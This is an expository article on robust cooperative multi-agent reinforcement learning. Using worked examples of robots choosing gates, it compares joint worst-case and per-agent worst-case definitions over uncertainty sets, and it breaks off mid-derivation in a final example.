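# Robust multi-agent decision making: per-agent and joint worst cases

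## Cooperative decisions, action values and uncertainty sets

Robust multi-agent decision making studies how several agents can act well together when their model of the environment may be wrong. The agents might be warehouse robots, a building's heating controllers or the players on one side of a video game. They learn in a simulator or from past records, then act in an environment that behaves somewhat differently. To prepare for this, the planner usually defines a set of environments that seem possible, assumes an adversary will pick the most harmful one, and looks for the actions that do best under that assumption. This method has a settled meaning for a single agent but two possible meanings for a team. The adversary can pick the environment that most harms the team, or a separate environment for each agent that most harms that agent, and the two interpretations sometimes lead to different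 actions.

Comparing per-agent and joint worst cases requires ideas from two fields. Cooperative reinforcement learning provides methods for splitting a team's goal into scores that its members can use separately. Robust dynamic programming, a branch of operations research, provides methods for computing a worst case over many steps.

### One reward for the whole team

In a simple example, two robots, A and B, carry goods across a yard with a north gate and a south gate. Each robot picks a gate. A joint action consists of one action for each agent, so the pair has four: north-north, north-south, south-north and south-south, with A's gate named first. The yard's owner pays the team for what arrives, and neither robot has a reward of its own.

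The standard formal model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) and *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) both build on it. A Dec-POMDP has states $s$, a list of actions for each agent, a reward $r(s,\mathbf a)$ for taking joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. It also has a model, or kernel, $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The probabilities for one state and one joint action form a row of the model. Agents need not see the whole state. Agent $i$ receives an observation of it and can base its choices only on its local history $h_i$, the record of its own observations and actions.

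The joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}^P$ is the team's expected discounted reward under model $P$ if it takes a given joint action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Qu and colleagues assume that the agents' observations, put together, reveal the state. The joint value then depends only on the state and the joint action, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}^P(s,\mathbf a)=r(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\max_{\mathbf a'}Q_{\text{tot}}^P(s',\mathbf a').$$

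In words, an action is worth its reward now plus the discounted average worth of wherever it leads.

Suppose that the two robots carry one long beam and each chooses the north or south gate. The trip ends one step later in a clean delivery (reward 20), a late delivery (reward 7.5) or a jam (reward 0). If both choose north, a clean delivery and a jam are equally likely. If both choose south, a late delivery is certain. If they choose different gates, the beam jams. With $\gamma=0.8$ and no reward before the end, north-north has value $0.8\times10=8$, south-south has value $0.8\times7.5=6$, and the mixed choices have value 0. The greedy joint action, meaning the one with the highest value, is north-north.

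### Training together and acting apart

A central controller with this table and a radio link to both robots would send them north, but often no such controller is available when the robots must act. Links fail or are too slow, each robot sees only its own corner of the yard, and the table grows exponentially with the number of robots. Twenty robots with two gates each have 1,048,576 joint actions, while scoring each robot's gates separately takes only forty scores.

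One could also train each robot on its own, without building the large table. However, the other robots' behaviour would keep changing as they learned, and Son and colleagues point out that independent learning cannot guarantee convergence. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which an algorithm pools all the agents' observations and actions during training, and each agent afterwards acts only on its local history.

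After training, each agent keeps an individual value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, which scores each of its own actions based on what it has observed. Although this score is called a value, it does not estimate an expected individual reward, because the agents have no individual rewards. Adding 1 to all of A's scores and subtracting 1 from all of B's changes neither robot's choices nor the sum of their scores. The ranking of an agent's actions is therefore meaningful but the absolute level of its scores is not, which matters when asking which environment makes an agent's value lowest.

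The scores are useful if the separate choices add up to a good joint choice. Son and colleagues named this requirement individual-global-max, or IGM. In the form that Qu and colleagues use, it reads

$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_N}Q_N(h_N,a_N)\Big)\subseteq\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a),$$

where $\mathbf h$ collects the local histories of all $N$ agents. Each agent takes its own greedy action, and the combination must be one of the best joint actions. (Qu and colleagues extend the requirement to worst-case values under the name distributionally robust IGM, or DrIGM.) Son and colleagues wrote the condition with an equals sign, and the difference shows up in ties. If both gates were worth 8 to the beam carriers, the best joint actions would be north-north and south-south, and no two separate lists of favourite gates combine into exactly those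 two. The version with inclusion is content as soon as both robots lean north.

IGM is easy to satisfy for one fixed joint history: each agent scores its own part of some best joint action 1 and everything else 0. It is harder to satisfy across joint histories, because each agent's scores can depend only on its local history. If only B can see whether the north gate is shut, A's right choice depends on something A has not observed, and no score $Q_A(h_A,\cdot)$ can rank the gates correctly in both cases. Son and colleagues therefore call a task factorisable only if suitable individual values exist for every joint history.

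### Three ways to factorise a joint value

Value factorisation means learning the joint value as a function of individual values, so that each agent can choose its action alone. Most of the literature uses one of three rules, each of which is sufficient for IGM.

The simplest is additive. Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, assume

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_{i}Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

This suits robots with separate errands. If A's parcel is worth 5 by the north gate and 3 by the south, and B's is worth 3 and 2, the four joint values are 8, 7, 6 and 5. If each robot maximises its own term, together they maximise the total. A quick test for two agents with two actions each is whether north-north plus south-south equals north-south plus south-north. Here both sums are 13. The beam fails the test because its sums are 14 and 0.

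QMIX, a second method, asks only that the joint value never fall when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Suppose the robots carry two halves of one machine, and the owner pays 10 only if both arrive intact. A's half survives with probability 0.9 by the north gate and 0.6 by the south, and B's with probability 0.8 and 0.5, independently of each other. Ignoring discounting, the joint value is $10\,Q_AQ_B$, where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the survival probabilities. It is 7.2 if both go north, 4.5 if only A does, 4.8 if only B does, and 3.0 if neither does. These values are not additive, since $7.2 + 3.0 = 10.2$ but $4.5 + 4.8 = 9.3$. Still, raising either robot's individual value always raises the joint value. In practice, a neural network combines the individual values, and its designers keep its weights non-negative.

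A monotone rule still cannot represent the beam example. If A's score for north is at least its score for south, the rule makes north at least as good for the team whatever B does. But when B goes south, A going north lowers the team's value from 6 to 0. If A scores south higher, the same contradiction arises when B goes north. A's better gate depends on B's choice, so no single ranking of A's gates is right in both cases.

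QTRAN gives up on reproducing the joint value everywhere. Write $\bar{\mathbf a}$ for the combination of the agents' greedy actions. The method looks for individual values that satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)-Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)+V_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if }\mathbf a=\bar{\mathbf a},\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the correction term $V_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h)=\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)-\sum_iQ_i(h_i,\bar a_i)$. Rearranged, the inequality has a plain meaning: when agents leave their greedy actions, the sum of their individual losses may not exceed the team's loss. The beam passes. Let each robot score north 4 and south 3. The sum at north-north is 8, so the correction is zero. If one robot strays, it loses 1 and the team loses 8. If both go south, they lose 2 between them and so does the team.

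Son and colleagues tested a one-state game that is neither additive nor monotone, and QTRAN found the best joint action where VDN and QMIX did not. It is less clear which tasks QTRAN can factorise. *QTRAN* claims the method can factorise any factorisable task, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the proofs establish only that the method satisfies IGM, and adds that more recent methods often outperform it. Ties are a reason to accept the objection, at least if one defines IGM by inclusion. If both gates were worth 8, going south together would be as good as going north together, so neither robot could prefer north even slightly without violating the inequality. Without a preference, the robots may pick different gates, even though scores that satisfy IGM exist.

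### Sets of possible models

Everything so far assumes that the model $P$ is known. A robust treatment starts from a nominal model $P^0$, the planner's best estimate, and surrounds it with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of models from which the adversary may choose. Work on teams often uses two shapes for this set. Both have a size $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and apply to each row $p^0$ of the nominal model.

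The total-variation ball contains every row $q$ with

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p^0)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|q(s')-p^0(s')\big|\le\rho.$$

Because of the factor of one half, $\rho$ is the most probability that the adversary can move from some outcomes to others. Wang (2026) notes in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, with the standard form of the ball, the adversary can move probability even to states that have zero probability under the nominal model.

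The contamination set contains every row of the form

$$q=(1-\rho)\,p^0+\rho\,\nu,\qquad \nu\ \text{any distribution.}$$

A contaminated row follows the nominal model $p^0$ with weight $1-\rho$ and an arbitrary distribution $\nu$ with weight $\rho$. Its total-variation distance from the nominal row is $\rho\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu,p^0)$, which is at most $\rho$. The contamination set is therefore contained in the total-variation ball of radius $\rho$, so its worst case is no worse than the ball's.

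The choice of $\rho$ is partly statistical. Robust dynamic programming took its present form in two 2005 articles, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In the 2002 technical report that preceded his article, Iyengar uses counts of past transitions to build, for each row, a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The set shrinks as the counts grow, and a total-variation ball of suitable radius encloses it.

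### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

The adversary's options depend on the possible rows for each situation and on whether choosing one row restricts the choice of others. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary chooses the transition probabilities of each state and joint action independently of the others. Formally, the set is a Cartesian product of one set $\mathcal P_{s,\mathbf a}$ per row. Iyengar describes this as an independence assumption, meaning that the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones.

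Iyengar also gives a case where the rectangularity assumption is wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The unknown share of blue balls fixes the probabilities at both stages, but a rectangular set lets the adversary use a different share at each stage, even though the urn has not changed. Similarly, in a problem that returns to the same state many times, a rectangular adversary may change the row on every visit, even if the real uncertainty concerns an unknown constant. However, Iyengar proved that if the decision maker's rule depends only on the current state and stays the same over time, an adversary who must fix its rows once does exactly as much damage as one who may keep changing them.

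What the assumption buys is a recursion. Under rectangularity the worst-case, or robust, joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(s,\mathbf a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}Q_{\text{tot}}^P(s,\mathbf a)$ satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(s,\mathbf a)=r(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,\mathbf a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_{\mathbf a'}Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(s',\mathbf a').$$

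Only the inner minimum is new, and it is computed separately for each row. Applying the right-hand side to two different tables of values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single solution. The extra computation is modest. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, Iyengar's robust iteration needed about as many sweeps as the ordinary one and took close to twice as long. In simulated stopping problems, the robust policy for 95 percent confidence performed about 15 percent worse than the ordinary policy on the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary.

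A backup is one evaluation of the right-hand side. For the beam, let $\rho=0.25$. With the contamination set, the adversary controls a quarter of the probability and puts it all on a jam. The north row's average falls from 10 to $0.75\times10+0.25\times0=7.5$, and discounting gives 6. With the total-variation ball, the adversary moves probability 0.25 from the best outcome to the worst. The probability of a clean delivery at the north gate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the average falls to $0.25\times20=5$, and discounting gives 4. At the south gate, a late delivery is the only nominal outcome, so both adversaries have the same effect. The average becomes $0.75\times7.5=5.625$, and the backup is 4.5.

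| Joint action | Nominal model | Contamination set | Total-variation ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| north-north | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| south-south | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| different gates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robots should go south against the total-variation ball, but they should still go north against the contamination set of the same size. The contamination backup always equals $1-\rho$ times the nominal average plus $\rho$ times the lowest value of any state, and that lowest value is the same whatever the team does. If $\rho$ is the same for every row, the best policy against the contamination set is therefore the best policy for the nominal model with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, here 0.6 instead of 0.8. This makes the team more short-sighted without making it avoid the north gate in particular, whereas the total-variation adversary does more harm where there is a good outcome to take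 away.

With the total-variation backup, a robust value also depends on whether the adversary acts on the transition row of each joint action or on the row a single agent sees after averaging over its teammates. Wang shows this with a small case in which two next states have values 0 and 1, $\rho$ is one half, and a teammate chooses with equal probability between two actions, one leading to each state. The worst-case values of the two joint actions are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. If one instead averages the rows first and then applies the adversary, the result is 0. For the contamination set, both orders give the same value.

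### When one model is worst for every joint action

The definition of the robust joint value takes a separate minimum for each state and joint action, and in principle a different model could attain each minimum. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, one model attains them all, provided that the minima exist. They do exist for both sets above when the number of states is finite.

At the solution of the robust Bellman equation, some row attains the inner minimum for each state and joint action. Because the set is rectangular, choosing one such row for each pair gives a model $P^*$ in the set. Replacing the minimum with $P^*$ turns the robust equation into the ordinary Bellman equation of $P^*$, so the robust values are the joint values under $P^*$. Under any other model in the set, the right-hand side is at least as large everywhere, so the joint values are too. $P^*$ therefore minimises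 the value of every joint action in every state at once. This is consistent with what Nilim and El Ghaoui call perfect duality in their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, which means that the outcome is the same whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first. For the beam and the total-variation ball, $P^*$ assigns probability only 0.25 to a clean delivery at the north gate and also assigns probability 0.25 to a jam at the south gate.

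Now suppose the owner knows that exactly one of the two gate motors is faulty, but not which one. A faulty motor changes its own gate's row to the one in $P^*$ and leaves the other gate's row nominal. The uncertainty set therefore has two models.

| Joint action | North motor faulty | South motor faulty | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| north-north | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| south-south | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

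The last column repeats the earlier robust values, but neither model produces that column. The uncertainty set couples the north and south rows, because a bad north row comes only with a good south row, so no model in the set is the worst case for both.

This kind of coupling does not necessarily make a problem hard to compute. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish sets that are products over states and actions from sets that are products over states only, which they call s-rectangular and which let the adversary link the actions available in one state. They show that these two families are the only ones for which dynamic programming can evaluate policies whatever the rewards are. For unrestricted sets, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The faulty motors form an s-rectangular set, because the robots make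 their only decision in a single state. Dynamic programming therefore still works, though it has to consider all the joint actions in a state together. Randomising can raise the guaranteed value for an s-rectangular set like this one, though it never does when the set is a product over states and actions. If both robots follow one coin toss that the adversary cannot foresee, they average 5 with a faulty north motor and 6.25 with a faulty south motor, so they are guaranteed an average of 5, which is more than any fixed joint action guarantees.

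Without the coin, the safest joint action is south-south, which guarantees 4.5. Its worst case is the model with the faulty south motor. If the robots took that model as their forecast and chose greedily, they would drive north, because north is worth 8 in that model and south only 4.5. But if the north motor were the faulty one, they would get only 4.

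## Two definitions of robustness for a team: the joint worst case and per-agent worst cases

When exactly one gate motor was faulty, the adversary targeted only the value of a whole joint action. After training, however, each robot has only its own scores, not a table of joint values. A designer who knows the robust methods for single agents may want to apply them to each robot's scores separately, which gives a second definition of the worst case.

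### One minimum, or one for each agent

The joint definition is the one used so far. It scores a joint action $\mathbf a$ at joint history $\mathbf h$ by

$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}Q_{\text{tot}}^P(\mathbf h,\mathbf a),$$

the robust joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}$, and the team takes a joint action for which this number is highest. The infimum, written inf, is the greatest number that none of the values falls below. It equals the minimum whenever a minimum exists.

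Under the per-agent definition, each agent $i$ instead computes

$$\underline Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}Q_i^P(h_i,a_i),$$

where $Q_i^P$ is its individual value if $P$ is the true model, and it takes the action for which $\underline Q_i$ is highest. All the agents search the same uncertainty set, but each one keeps the model that is worst for itself. Qu and colleagues note that this formula is the common one in robust learning for single agents. With one agent the two definitions are identical. With several, the second puts side by side numbers that may come from different models.

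### What the separate worst cases add up to

Suppose the joint value is additive in every model of the set, so that $Q_{\text{tot}}^P(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_iQ_i^P(h_i,a_i)$. Fix a joint history and a joint action. No agent's value under any model $P$ is below that agent's own infimum, so

$$\sum_i\underline Q_i(h_i,a_i)\;\le\;\sum_iQ_i^P(h_i,a_i)\;=\;Q_{\text{tot}}^P(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P.$$

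The left-hand side does not depend on $P$. It is therefore a lower bound on all the joint values, and it cannot exceed the greatest lower bound:

$$\sum_i\underline Q_i(h_i,a_i)\;\le\;Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a).$$

Provided the minima exist, the two sides are equal at a joint action exactly when a single model minimises every agent's term. Under such a model, the joint value is the sum of the separate minima, so the joint minimum is no higher than that sum. Conversely, suppose the two sides are equal and let $P^*$ minimise the joint value. The differences $Q_i^{P^*}(h_i,a_i)-\underline Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ then sum to zero. None is negative, so each is zero, and $P^*$ minimises every term.

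The joint worst case can be higher than the sum of the per-agent worst cases. In a small example, robot A works at the north gate and robot B at the south gate, and each earns a reward of 1 if its gate stays open and 0 otherwise. One of two winds always blows. The south wind shuts only the south gate, so A and B earn (1, 0), and the north wind shuts only the north gate, so they earn (0, 1). Each robot's worst-case reward is 0, but the team earns a total of 1 under either wind. The two individual worst cases can't happen together, because neither wind shuts both gates.

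Rectangularity does not make the two definitions agree here. It ensures that one model minimises the joint value of every joint action, but both winds are candidate rows for the same joint action, and each robot has a different worst row. Replacing the two certain winds with probabilities does not make the definitions agree either. Suppose the forecast gives each wind probability 0.5, and the adversary chooses from a total-variation ball or a contamination set with $\rho=0.25$. The adversary can cut the probability of A's good wind to 0.25 with the ball and to 0.375 with the contamination set. The same holds for B's good wind, but the team's total stays at 1 in both cases.

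The result changes if the set also allows a storm that shuts both gates, even when the forecast gives the storm probability zero:

| Uncertainty set, $\rho=0.25$ | A's worst-case value | B's worst-case value | Sum | Joint worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, two winds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contamination, two winds | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Total variation, storm possible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
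| Contamination, storm possible | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the two sides of the inequality are equal because the storm is a worst outcome for both robots, so the same contaminated model is worst for both. A total-variation adversary also chooses which outcomes to take probability from. It hurts A most by taking probability from the south wind, and B most by taking it from the north wind.

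The inequality holds even without additivity, as long as the combining rule is monotone, like QMIX's, and the same in every model. Combining the individual minima then gives a joint value no higher than the one under any single model. In the example of the two halves of one machine, A's half might survive with probability 0.5 and B's with 0.8 in one kind of weather, and with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 in the other. The joint values are 4 and 3.6, so the joint worst-case value is 3.6. Combining the separate minima gives $10\times0.5\times0.4=2$.

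### When the gap affects the choice

In the additive case, let $\Delta(\mathbf a)$ be the gap between the joint worst-case value of a joint action $\mathbf a$ and the sum of the per-agent worst-case values, which measures how pessimistic the per-agent definition is about $\mathbf a$. If $\Delta$ is the same for all joint actions, both definitions rank them identically. If it varies, the rankings can differ. Qu and colleagues give an example with four joint actions in which the per-agent definition leads the team to choose a worse one.

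The gap also limits the damage. Let $\mathbf a^J$ be a best joint action under the joint definition and $\mathbf a^S$ the combination that the agents choose under the per-agent definition. The agents' separate choices maximise the sum of their separate worst-case values, so that sum is at least as high at $\mathbf a^S$ as at $\mathbf a^J$. It follows that

$$Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a^J)-Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a^S)\;\le\;\Delta(\mathbf a^J)-\Delta(\mathbf a^S)\;\le\;\Delta(\mathbf a^J).$$

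The team's worst-case loss from using the per-agent definition is thus at most the gap at the joint action that is best under the joint definition. If one model is worst for every agent at that action, the loss is zero, even if the agents' worst models differ at every other action.

### Three things an individual value can be

So far we have not specified what agent $i$'s "individual value" $Q_i^P$ measures. Researchers use the term for at least three different quantities, and the per-agent definition makes much more sense for some of them than for others.

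An agent may have its own reward. If robots A and B belong to different contractors and each contractor keeps what its robot earns, $Q_A^P$ is A's expected discounted income under $P$. The lowest such income is a property of the environment and the robots' behaviour, and A's owner has good reason to want to know it. Qu and colleagues report that most earlier work on uncertain models with several agents is about finding Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, and that much of it assumes individual rewards. Each agent may then also have its own uncertainty set, as in the robust Markov games discussed later.

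Alternatively, the designer may give every agent a copy of the team's reward. Then $Q_i^P(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=Q_{\text{tot}}^P(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)$ for every agent, model and joint action. If all the agents use the same uncertainty set, they take the infimum of the same numbers over the same set. Each agent's worst-case value is then the robust joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)$ itself, and the two definitions coincide. In the two winds, each robot's copy is always 1. (The copies add up to 2 because they count the team's reward twice. Dividing each by the number of agents restores the sum.)

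These copies score joint actions, but a robot that acts alone needs a score for its own action. Suppose A scores a gate by the best joint value the team could reach if A chose it. A's worst case is then an infimum over models of a maximum over B's actions, which can be higher than the best joint worst-case value available with that gate. The two are equal for a rectangular set in which the minima exist, because a single model minimises the value of every joint action.

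The third kind of individual value is a learned share of the team's reward, which value factorisation produces. Training constrains only how the shares combine. The team earns 1 in each of the two winds, and the shares could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), as before. They could also be one half each in both winds, in which case the separate worst-case values add up to 1 and the gap disappears. If they were (10, −9) and (−9, 10), the separate worst-case values would add up to −18.

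Even the agents' choices can depend on the split. Suppose A scores its north gate 0 under a first model and 2 under a second, and its south gate 3 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 for north and 1 for south, so A goes south. Adding 5 to both of A's scores under the first model and subtracting 5 from both of B's changes neither the joint values nor each robot's favourite gate under each model. But A now scores north 5 and 2, and south 8 and 1. The lowest scores are 2 for north and 1 for south, so A goes north.

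This problem is more basic than excessive caution. For learned shares, the per-agent worst case depends on how training divided the total under each model, and nothing in the environment determines that division. Qu and colleagues make the related point that robust individual values are ill-defined in advance because no individual rewards exist. To use such values, a designer has to add a rule that ties them to something the environment does determine.

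### A promise to the team, or to every member

Where agents do have rewards of their own, neither definition is a mistake. Suppose that each robot facing the two winds can instead work indoors for a certain 0.4. The four joint actions then have the following guarantees:

| Joint action | Earnings in south wind (A, B) | Earnings in north wind (A, B) | Team's lowest total | Each robot's lowest earnings (A, B) |
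|---|---|---|---|---|
| both outdoors | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| A outdoors, B indoors | 1, 0.4 | 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0, 0.4 |
| A indoors, B outdoors | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0 |
| both indoors | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Under the joint definition, both robots work outdoors, where the team always earns 1. Under the per-agent definition, both work indoors, where each robot always earns 0.4. If one owner collects all the earnings, working indoors brings in 0.2 less than working outdoors, whatever the weather. But if the robots belong to two contractors who each need 0.3 a day and cannot share their earnings, working outdoors puts one of them out of business.

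The pair (0, 0) for working outdoors is therefore a valid guarantee, though it predicts the robots' earnings poorly. Each robot earns at least 0 whichever wind blows, and no larger pair of guarantees would be valid. The sum of the per-agent guarantees is also a valid guarantee for the team, though it is usually lower than the team's joint worst case. If the contractors can agree to split the proceeds equally, working outdoors guarantees each of them 0.5, and they too should use the joint definition.

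For cooperative teams, Qu and colleagues choose the joint definition because they consider the robustness of the whole system more important than that of any one agent. This reasoning seems right for a team with a single reward, since the members have nothing of their own to lose. It would be poor reasoning if the "team" consisted of patients, households or firms.

### Objectives in place of agents

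Researchers in multi-objective optimisation faced the same choice before value factorisation existed. In their problems, a decision maker has several objectives, such as cost and quality, and does not know which scenario will occur. The objectives correspond to agents and the scenarios to models. Since this literature usually minimises costs, the worst case is the highest cost. A decision is efficient if no other decision lowers one cost without raising another.

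In 2012 Kuroiwa and Lee proposed computing the worst case of each objective separately and choosing decisions whose vectors of worst cases are efficient. This is the per-agent definition with the signs reversed. *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems* (Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel, 2014) instead extends minmax robustness by keeping the whole set of outcomes that a decision can have. One decision rules out another if, for every outcome of the first, the second has some outcome that is at least as bad on all objectives and worse on at least one.

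*Min-ordering and max-ordering scalarization methods for multi-objective robust optimization* (Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom, 2018) compares the two methods on three decisions and two scenarios. The first decision costs (1.5, 1.5) in both scenarios. The second costs (0.5, 4) or (4, 0.5), depending on the scenario, and the third costs (1, 3) or (3, 1). Taking the worst case of each cost separately gives (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) and (3, 3), so only the first decision is efficient under that method, while all three are efficient under the set-based comparison. The third decision's total cost is 4 in both scenarios, but its vector of worst cases adds up to 6. Schmidt and colleagues warn that such a vector can differ significantly from any outcome that can occur.

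They also give a condition under which the two methods agree. If each objective depends on its own uncertain parameter, and the uncertainty set is a product of one set for each parameter, then all the worst values can occur together. In *The relationship between multi-objective robustness concepts and set-valued optimization*, Ide, Köbis and colleagues (2014) write Kuroiwa and Lee's formula with a separate parameter and uncertainty set for each objective, so the vector of separate worst cases is a possible outcome. That vector becomes too pessimistic when later users apply the formula to a scenario that all the objectives share. For the robots, the condition would hold if A's earnings depended only on the north motor, B's only on the south motor, and both motors could fail on the same day.

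Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2013), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, have a practical reason to care about shared scenarios, because they plan proton therapy for cancer. They argue that separate worst cases sacrifice quality under errors that can occur in order to protect against combinations that cannot. They also observe that the worst case of several objectives is not well defined until somebody has decided how much each objective matters. Once that is settled, a function $u$ can combine the costs $f(x;s)$ of decision $x$ in scenario $s$ into one number, and the problem becomes

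$$\min_x\ \max_{s}\ u\big(f(x;s)\big).$$

This definition first combines the costs using $u$, then takes a single worst case. If $u$ adds the costs, this is the joint definition for an additive team. A team with a single reward has already set its priorities, so it has a well-defined worst case, unlike a planner with several unranked objectives.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson prove that if $u$ rises whenever any one cost rises, every solution of this problem passes the set-based test of Ehrgott and colleagues. The test is too lenient to serve as a decision rule. In one of their examples, a decision has costs (1, 4), (1, 1) or (4, 1) depending on the scenario, and an alternative has costs (0, 2), (2, 2) or (2, 0). The first decision passes the test because none of its outcomes is worse than the alternative's outcome (2, 2) on both objectives. However, the alternative is better under both the joint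 and the per-agent definition, since its highest total is 4 rather than 5 and its separate worst cases are (2, 2) rather than (4, 4).

A team that cares only about its worst-off member gets the same worst case whether it uses one adversary for the whole team or a separate one for each member. Schmidt and colleagues imagine a student organisation that picks one dish to serve in several towns, sets prices according to uncertain local food costs, and wants the highest price in any town to be as low as possible. That highest price is the same whether the organisation takes the worst case over scenarios first or over towns first.

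### One nature against the whole team

Team decision theory studies agents who share a goal but have different information. An early treatment was Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955), which appeared in a statistics journal in 1962. In the standard problem, each member chooses an action based only on its own measurement of an uncertain state. The team aims to minimise the expected value of a single shared loss, which depends on the state and all the members' actions. The 1962 article showed that if the loss is quadratic and all random variables are Gaussian, some optimal rule makes each member's action a linear function of its measurement. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general problem NP-hard.

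Gattami and Bernhardsson (2007), in *Minimax Team Decision Problems*, replaced the expected cost with a worst case. In their version nature chooses a vector $x$, player $i$ sees only $y_i=C_ix$ and responds with $u_i=\mu_i(y_i)$, and the team solves

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{x\ne0}\ \frac{J(x,u)}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

where $J$ is a quadratic cost and sup is the counterpart of inf for the highest value. Dividing by the squared length of $x$ keeps nature from raising the cost simply by choosing a longer vector. Gattami and Bernhardsson prove that if the problem has a solution, linear rules are again optimal, and that solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of convex problem, finds them. Gattami, Rantzer and Bernhardsson (2012), in *Robust Team Decision Theory*, published the general result for any number of players.

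The players see different parts of $x$, which limits what each can do about the worst case, but the formula contains only one $x$ and one cost, so they share a single worst case. This is the joint definition. In some problems, having a single adversary makes the calculation easier. When one player's action changes what another observes, the first has an incentive to signal through its action, and Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that linear rules may then fail to minimise the expected cost. Gattami (2012), in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive*, proves that linear rules solve the worst-case version if the cost of acting is high enough relative to the action's effect on what others observe.

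A per-agent version of the minimax problem would let nature choose a separate vector for each player. Suppose $x$ has two components, the cost is the sum of their squares, and each player's share is the square of one component. The ratio in the formula is then 1 for every $x$. A player's share is largest when nature puts the whole length of the vector into that player's component, so each player would prepare for a ratio of 1. Together they would prepare for a total of 2, twice what any single $x$ can produce.

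## A two-agent example in which per-agent worst cases choose the wrong joint action

Preparing for an impossibly bad outcome does harm only if it changes how the agents act. Qu and colleagues describe a small problem where this happens in Example 1 of their appendix. Two agents each guard against their own worst model, and they choose a joint action that guarantees 0.6 when another would have guaranteed 0.7.

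### The models and the joint values

The problem has five states, $s_0$ to $s_4$, and starts in $s_0$. Both agents see the full state, and in $s_0$ each chooses action 1 or action 2. The pair (2,1) means that agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1. The joint action takes the team to one of the other four states, where it stays forever.

The uncertainty set contains two models. Under $P_1$ every transition is certain. $P_2$ differs from $P_1$ only at (1,2) and (2,1). It sends (1,2) to $s_2$ with probability 1/3 and to $s_3$ with probability 2/3, and it reverses these probabilities for (2,1). The joint values in $s_0$ are:

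| Joint action | Value under $P_1$ | Value under $P_2$ | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1,2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2,1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2,2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best joint actions in the worst case are (1,1) and (2,2). Both are completely safe, since the two models treat them identically.

The paper calls the four final states "absorbing states with zero reward", but its own numbers contradict this. The first step's reward depends only on the state and the joint action. If the team earned nothing afterwards, every joint action would have the same value under both models. The rewards must therefore come from the final states, and the $P_2$ column shows how large they are. If $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the rewards per step in $s_2$ and $s_3$, then

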